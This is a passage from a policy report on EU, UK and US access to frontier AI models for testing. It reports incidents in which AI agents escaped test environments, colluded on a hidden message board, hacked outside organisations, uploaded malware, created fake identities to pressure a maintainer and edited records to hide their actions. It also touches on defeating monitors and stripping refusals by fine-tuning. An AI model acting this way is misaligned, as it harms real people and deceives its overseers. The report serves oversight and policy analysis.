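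Anthropic may have given ENISA access because of the new powers. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic had declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Regnier then said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the powers began. But Anthropic had offered access in principle before the summer, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" rather than legal pressure, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the powers made the difference.

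The AI Office needs staff who can use the access it has the power to demand. It had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web puts the team that began enforcement in August at 36 people. Britain's AISI has over 100 technical staff and no law to enforce, whereas the AI Office's staff must also read model reports, pursue incidents and prepare legal cases against some of the world's richest companies.

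The Commission can appoint outside evaluators from the 60-member scientific panel without an open call. The panel includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who has written on auditing AI developers. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, with separate contracts for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. That is well below Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of the yearly cost of a national testing capacity, though it would pay for only part of the AI Office's work.

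Compute should be less of a constraint than staff. When the Commission demands access, it can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so the provider's own computers can run most of the computation. The Commission would need its own cluster only if it wanted to study a copy of the weights, and a small one would be enough.

The AI Office is still developing methods for using its legal powers. In November it asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop for January 2027 on basic questions, such as how long evaluators should stay and what they may publish. Hungary has separately proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena.

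### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of the new powers concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them.

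Anthropic had a similar problem when one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to The Next Web, the company published an assessment on 9 September showing that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers download software. News of ENISA's access to Mythos 5 came the next day.

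Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's government-run AISI also recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, across ten evaluation runs. If the AI Office starts testing agents with hacking skills, it will need its own secure test environments, or it will have to rely on those of the companies it is investigating.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said in October that the first such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run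 in environments they can't break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

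A formal investigation wouldn't quickly lead to a fine. The Commission would first have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company could also ask to see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts would see the most confidential parts. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and that period restarts when it takes an investigative step. But the models change every few months, so the companies might have retired the ones that escaped before the Commission reaches a decision.

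### Does the Act cover tests and in-house models?

The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and lawyers argue that the escapes fall outside the Act because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

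People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. On this reading, a company that sells a powerful model in Europe must consider what the model might do to outsiders during internal testing.

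How well the exclusion works as a defence depends on which model escaped and when. It covers work done before a model reaches the market, so it is a poor defence for tests on a model that Europeans could already buy but a much better one for tests on an unreleased model. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test counts as such once it reaches the live internet. This argument seems weaker, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

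The Commission must also connect the incidents to Europe, since the Act deals with systemic risk "at Union level". It asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, so it may not be clear whether it counts as one.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't cover models they use only in-house. The Act's preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model might fail the first condition if it writes most of the code for a product on sale in Europe, and the second if it hacks an outside organisation.

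If the lawyers for the companies are right, the Commission has no authority over the testing stage, when the worst known incidents occurred. It could inspect a finished product in great detail but have no authority over a more capable model that the same company was testing on a computer connected to the internet. European institutions could be among the victims, as could anyone who downloads software from PyPI. Excluding testing makes sense for a university laboratory, but the exclusion is poorly suited to a test in which about 700 agents can join an attack on an outside company.

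### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

The June order ended about a month before the Commission's new powers took effect. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that ENISA and Anthropic met in San Francisco on 18 June, while the order was in force, to negotiate access. They could discuss terms, but Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let ENISA use Mythos 5.

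If Washington issued another order like June's, barring all foreigners from a model, European customers and regulators would lose access to it at the same time. The Commission could still ask for documents about the period when the model was on sale, but there would be little left in Europe to restrict.

A narrower American order would be harder to deal with. The US government could let Anthropic sell hosted access in Europe but forbid it to give any foreign government the weights or a version with safeguards off. Anthropic would then be making money in Europe from a model it couldn't legally let the Commission examine properly. The AI Act has no exception for a company whose own government forbids it to comply. The Commission could take the American order into account when setting a fine, and the company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, but neither would give evaluators the access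 they need.

Anthropic would almost certainly obey Washington rather than Brussels. Breaching the AI Act can lead to fines and perhaps the loss of access to the European market, while wilfully breaching American export controls can send executives to prison. The company's staff, offices and most of its computers are also within reach of American law. Sending the Commission's evaluators to San Francisco wouldn't solve the problem, because the American rule on deemed exports could still apply to them there.

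The Commission might avoid part of this problem by appointing American experts. The scientific panel already has American members, and an American citizen could examine a model inside the United States without an export licence, then report the findings to Brussels. A summary of test results is less likely than the weights to count as controlled technology, though detailed results about a cyberattack might qualify. But the Commission would depend on people the US government could restrict, and its own staff couldn't repeat their tests.

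The EU has tried to prevent such a conflict by agreement. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, he first asked for guarantees of future access to American chips and models. According to Reiners, he got none. The EU had already received informal assurances that joining wouldn't oblige it to copy American export controls on chips, for instance on the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines.

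### What the European market is worth

The EU's leverage comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. A developer that wants to sell there has to comply with the AI Act, and may find it easier to use the same precautions everywhere. Many companies responded to the EU's data-protection law in a similar way, rebuilding their systems to European standards for all their customers.

Schwab and colleagues set out a disagreement about whether this will happen again. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to divide by market, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda (2025) had argued the opposite, reasoning that the code of practice's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Both seem right about different parts of the Act.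 OpenAI could give a detailed report to Brussels and nothing to Canberra. But if the Commission made it build a more secure test environment, people everywhere would benefit, including in Australia, because an agent that can't escape the environment can't attack anyone outside it.

A company can also avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with a version of Llama that could process images, though its complaints were mainly about data protection. A company could also withhold only its strongest model, offering it to partners elsewhere while selling Europeans a weaker one. Under the Act, supplying a model to European organisations counts as putting it on the market, even if it is free, so Anthropic probably brought the Mythos models under the Act when it gave them to partners in France, Germany and Italy. If it had left those partners out, the Commission would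 have had a weaker claim to inspect the models, and European companies couldn't have used them to repair their software.

American trade pressure makes enforcement riskier for the EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. The State Department later barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the United States. The Commission has kept enforcing its rules, but it has also agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act to help European companies compete, as The Next Web notes.

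Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks this kind of pressure makes enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He advises countries without a frontier developer to regulate how people use AI models instead. That would avoid some fights with Washington, but it wouldn't do much about agents that escape during a company's own tests, before deployment. The planned investigations are the first good test of his prediction. If the Commission opens them and insists on proper answers, enforcement of the Act is less fragile than he thinks.

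The Act gives Europe a right to much deeper access for evaluating models than it has used so far, and the AI Office's small staff will probably limit its evaluations sooner than the law does. The Act has already done more for auditing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer formal questions about their security and can be fined for false answers. The power to constrain a model is the hardest to use, because if the Commission withdrew a leading American model from the market, European banks and hospitals would lose it as they lost Fable 5 in June, and this time they would blame Brussels.

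## The September 2026 request to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute

Unlike the European Union, Britain has no law obliging American developers to open their models to inspection, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested American models since 2024, often before release. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

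### How AISI came to test American models

The British government set up the institute in 2023. In June of that year, its parent department employed one AI researcher (AISI, 2024). The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has over 100. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI and outside partners have put £27 million into the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended.

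AISI had to negotiate for access to closed models, because money and staff don't provide it. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release, according to its published record of its work. That April the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. Late that year they published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026.

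In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It argued that a state tester can add to what private testers do because it can use national-security information to design its tests.

AISI gets much deeper access than an ordinary customer, because developers let it switch off their classifiers. In November 2025 it reported on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it reported on its attempts to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models, which is close to auditing because it checks whether a company's precautions work. As far as is publicly known, though, the developers keep the weights.

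### The July evaluation of Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI set out to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI agent has to solve a hacking task, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It also gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it.

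The main finding, which had little to do with the comparison, was that agents in ten of the runs went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The table combines AISI's counts with the number of Mythos 5 runs given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
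| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases, because nothing but people's alertness had prevented it.

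Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these rates need careful interpretation. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Some agents overstepped even with the right instructions, though nobody had explicitly told them to leave real people alone.

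AISI researchers later rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded in its reasoning, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a test.

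Some observers thought AISI should have known better than to leave internet access open during the test, particularly after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the security specialist Bruce Schneier was kinder, and notes that AISI released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done after similar incidents. Both reactions seem fair, because AISI set up the test badly but found the problem itself and gave outsiders more to check than the companies did.

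### AISI's own stoppage

AISI's security team discovered the incident on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It disclosed all this on 4 August.

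The stoppage had nothing to do with Washington. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It promised tighter network controls, monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that each task could be solved as intended.

On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. By 23 October open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. The incident report gave no date for restoring staff access to the strongest models, but AISI evidently had it again by 28 September, when it published results on GPT-6 Astra. For part of August and perhaps September, AISI couldn't have run its riskiest cyber tests on a new American model even if the developer had offered one.

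### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September, about a month after AISI disclosed the incident. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Unnamed people told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

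Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. So the US government was involved in decisions about foreign access, but the announcement didn't identify who had decided to leave AISI out. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and other early reports presented the omission as Anthropic's choice.

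A different explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York on 22 September.

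On the day of that meeting, Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models, which would make Opus 5.5 the second model that Anthropic had kept from AISI in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. The evidence that AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 is much stronger.

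### "Our policy with every new frontier model"

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

Parts of this policy had been visible since June, when the same office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In August the administration met technology companies to finalise a pre-release security review of closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’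 AI models before release* (2026), but it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

By August, organisations also needed the US government's approval to get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models, according to a CNBC report described in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Even if participation was voluntary, both companies had reason to avoid annoying officials who could delay approval of their partners. Anthropic had also learned in June that the Commerce Department could take its models offline within hours.

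The official's claim of a consistent policy fits the record less well if "consistent" means that Britain always had to wait. AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release in June. The American review may have come before those tests or run alongside them, but it didn't keep AISI from taking part.

The stated reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since its first users can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable. But AISI wanted to test the model, and delaying testers' access protects American systems only if the testers might leak the model, misuse it or lose control of it. American officials could reasonably have cited the July incident as evidence of the risk of losing control, though none is reported to have done so. That argument would have been awkward because OpenAI's and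 Anthropic's own test environments had failed that summer.

The reason is very weak for a model already on sale. Once any British customer could use Opus 5.5, keeping AISI from testing it with safeguards off did little to stop an attacker from finding flaws in American systems, but it prevented British officials from learning how much of the model's capability the safeguards were blocking.

### Who vouches for what

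Neither government is known to have published the request, so most of the story relies on anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, speaking on the record |
| The National Cyber Director's office asked both companies to wait | Politico's report, which an unnamed British official confirmed to Bloomberg |
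| The aim was to secure American systems first | One unnamed senior US official, in Politico |
| Anthropic went along with the request | Politico's reading of the company's conduct; Anthropic declined to comment |
| The administration reversed the request | The Telegraph |

The request is fairly well established, since a British official confirmed it. Whether it caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 is less clear. Nobody has said publicly when the White House made the request, and Anthropic might have had its own reasons for keeping the model from AISI. For instance, it might have been wary of sending a stronger version to the same laboratory after the July incident. But the company's announcement mentioned coordination with the US government and no concern about AISI's security, so the request remains the likelier explanation.

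OpenAI's part is harder to judge. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House didn't reply to either outlet. On 28 September, four days after the Politico report, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI may have shared the model before the request or after the American review. Or AISI may have tested it through ordinary customer access, though its other work with OpenAI makes that less likely.

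### Reversal, and access since October

Britain's public response in September was mild. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI didn't have the Anthropic model, and the press reported no threat of retaliation. Without a law like the AI Act, Britain had little to threaten the companies with.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account published in the Straits Times the next day, attributed the news to the Telegraph and said that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded. The reversal therefore has weaker support than the request, which had a second source.

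The reports also did not explain why the administration changed its mind. It had begun to take a stronger interest in AI safety, and its AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. British lobbying may have helped. The British government was meanwhile preparing to press for tougher AI security measures and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which also draws on the Telegraph.

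The best public evidence of AISI's access since then concerns OpenAI's models. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

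AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. The December test still somewhat overstated the models' abilities, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the agents extra access at the start.

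AISI ran both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in building its recent ranges, and the Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. British officials could base that warning on tests that a British body had designed and run. But the report doesn't establish that AISI had access to the models before release, which is the access the White House had asked the companies to withhold. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three months earlier and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

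There is no comparable public evidence that Anthropic has resumed the access it interrupted in September. By 25 November AISI had published no report devoted to Mythos 5.1 or to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced that month. The December report covers only OpenAI's models and says that AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models on the range in future. AISI may still have had private access to either newer model, because it doesn't publish a separate report on everything it tests (it didn't for its work on Fable 5's safeguards, for example).

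### What nobody outside the United States could check

The most important unanswered question was whether Mythos 5.1 would still deceive real people to finish a task, as Mythos 5 had in July. AISI had just discovered that behavior when Anthropic released the new version, and the institute couldn't check whether the company had fixed the problem.

A first check could have taken as few as 13 runs. If Mythos 5.1 still overstepped in 9 of every 43 runs, the chance of seeing no such behaviour in 13 independent runs would be (34/43)¹³, or just under 5%. So 13 clean runs would have been reasonable evidence of an improvement, though not proof that the behaviour had gone. For the runs to be independent, AISI would have needed to keep the agents from helping one another. Even then, the new model might have behaved better only because it recognised the test.

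AISI did something similar for OpenAI in the same month. Its evaluation of 28 September found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations let AISI study this behaviour without giving the model real targets. AISI could presumably have compared Mythos 5 and 5.1 in the same way, despite the restrictions it had placed on its own cyber testing.

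Testers abroad also couldn't measure how much better Mythos 5.1 was at hacking than Mythos 5, or how well its safeguards worked. They could have begun testing most closed models through public access, as they could with Opus 5.5 after 22 September, but Mythos 5.1 wasn't on general sale and had gone only to American organisations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, didn't have the model either.

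The gap was fairly short. About a month passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal, and AISI might have lost part of that month to its own repairs. But the weeks before and just after a release are when a tester's findings can most easily change what a developer does. A November result may still help British banks defend themselves, but it is too late to delay a September release.

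American government tests replaced AISI's only for the American government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, the American government's testing body, had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI could therefore have examined Mythos 5.1, and the official's explanation implies that some American body did. No known public CAISI report resolves the question about the behaviour AISI had found in July.

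CAISI may not have been free to publish one. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to halt publication while the government set up a classified process. The Standing is a little-known site, and any halt can't have been complete, because CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. It may have applied only to American models, the ones allies would have wanted to read about.

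The US government could also have shared its results with Britain privately. The two governments exchange intelligence closely, and their 2024 agreement on AI testing covers research findings. Britain might then have learned what Mythos 5.1 could do, but it would have had to trust the American results, because AISI couldn't have repeated CAISI's tests or run others that CAISI hadn't thought of.

The episode prevented Britain from doing an evaluation it was well equipped to do, but left much of its other testing intact. The loss for auditing was narrower. AISI and Anthropic both published investigations of the July incident on 23 October, so outsiders could compare the two accounts, but both concerned Mythos 5 and couldn't be used to verify any claim about its successor.

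The request hardly changed Britain's power to constrain the models, because AISI never had a veto over releases. The White House kept a model from an allied government's testers, apparently without a legal order. Britain therefore had less to contest than in June, when the Commerce Department put its restrictions in a letter that an affected company could challenge in court.

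## Open-weight models and national computers as a fallback

A government can keep running an open-weight model on its own computers whatever the developer or the White House decides, so neither the June order nor the September request could have taken away a model that AISI had already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies store local copies of such models, keep enough computers to run them, and regularly practise switching critical services to them. They point out that, in a memorandum of June 2026, the American president similarly told America's own security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

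Open-weight models can keep a hospital running as a fallback, but they may be much less useful to a testing institute, which usually wants to know about one particular model. The best open-weight models also come from China, so an ally that relies on them becomes more dependent on China as it becomes less dependent on the United States.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that K3 was the first Chinese model AISI had assessed on its own.

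The testers used two main tests. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

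The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | About 76% on average |
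| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The 76% comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a news summary, and the other figures come from the two institutes. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

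K3 could therefore sometimes carry out a whole attack on a weak network, but it couldn't fully exploit a single flaw in a well-defended program. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because if American models had refused to write exploits, a model trained partly on their answers would learn little about them.

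The institutes called the assessment preliminary. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had a planted entry point and no active defenders. K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so it is much less certain than the other models' ratings.

The institutes also tested the American models with their safeguards off. That is the right way to compare underlying abilities, but it understates K3's usefulness to a criminal. A criminal who uses a public American model runs into filters, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

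The institutes ran only a selection of their tests on K3 because of the way it was hosted, so the best-known government test of an open-weight model had some of the usual limits of testing a hosted one. AISI planned to run its usual set of cyber tests on K3 once the weights were out. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines.

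### What testers can do with a downloaded model

The most immediate gain is that testers can keep their questions private. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the institute tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services. The developers therefore didn't receive the questions. A government that runs a model on its own computers can also keep the questions from cloud companies.

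Testers who have a model's weights can also repeat a test as often as they can afford. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hundred attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600. If the model succeeded in ten of them, testers could put its true success rate between about 5% and 18%, a much narrower range than one success in ten attempts would give. The model also stays the same, so testers in Canada or Japan could run the same experiment on an identical copy a year later.

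Having a model's weights makes it much easier to find out what the model could do without its safeguards. AISI needs the developer to switch off a closed model's safeguards, but it can train the refusals out of an open model itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove refusals within minutes. Researchers can also use the weights to study a model's internal activity. AISI has a team for this kind of work, some of which requires the weights.

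Downloaded models are also easier to contain, at least in principle, because an agent built on one can run on a network with no link to the outside. An agent built on a hosted model needs a connection to the provider. Such isolation would have prevented AISI's accident in July, but testers still have to build the network properly. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that K3 itself had escaped from a testing environment in August.

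Good access to a model doesn't guarantee that anyone outside learns the test results. The former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the findings stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

An ally can't learn from any of this how Claude or GPT behaves. A model's behavior depends on its weights and training, and commercial products add filters outside the weights. In AISI's July runs, for example, someone who had tested only the five models that never overstepped would have had no warning about Mythos 5.

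Two models with the same score can also behave differently when a task gets difficult, even if one was distilled from the other. A distilled model may imitate its teacher's answers, but if distillation explains K3's failure to complete a single exploit, abilities can carry over very unevenly. There is no reason to expect a tendency to deceive people to carry over more reliably.

Skills and tools developed on open models carry over to closed ones. AISI can use an open model to develop a method for detecting deception, then apply it to a closed model when it next gets access. A government can also learn from open models what attackers may already have, which defenders need to know whether or not they ever get to test Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working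 attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

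Epoch AI has published several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's general capability index. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found a longer lag for hacking alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) used a different general index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

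| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
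| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | General ability | 177 days |

The choice of task explains much of the spread. Open models do relatively well on general knowledge and short problems, and worse on long attacks in which one mistake can end the attempt. AISI is less confident in its figure for long attacks because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model that stalls may either be unable to hack the next machine or have lost track of its plan.

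The size of the gap also depends on which dates are compared. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models. Developers may have had models at that level earlier, so the gap to the strongest existing models is probably longer.

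Benchmarks can overstate how capable open models are if their developers have trained for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This doesn't prove that developers trained for the public tests, since the two groups may differ in other ways, but a government planning a fallback should give more weight to the private ones.

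For an ally worried about cyberattacks, a lag of six or seven months is the safer planning assumption, and capabilities can change a lot in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed AISI's hardest cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra, released little more than two months later, solved it. An institute whose newest models were three months old could have missed that jump.

### Memory, chips and megawatts

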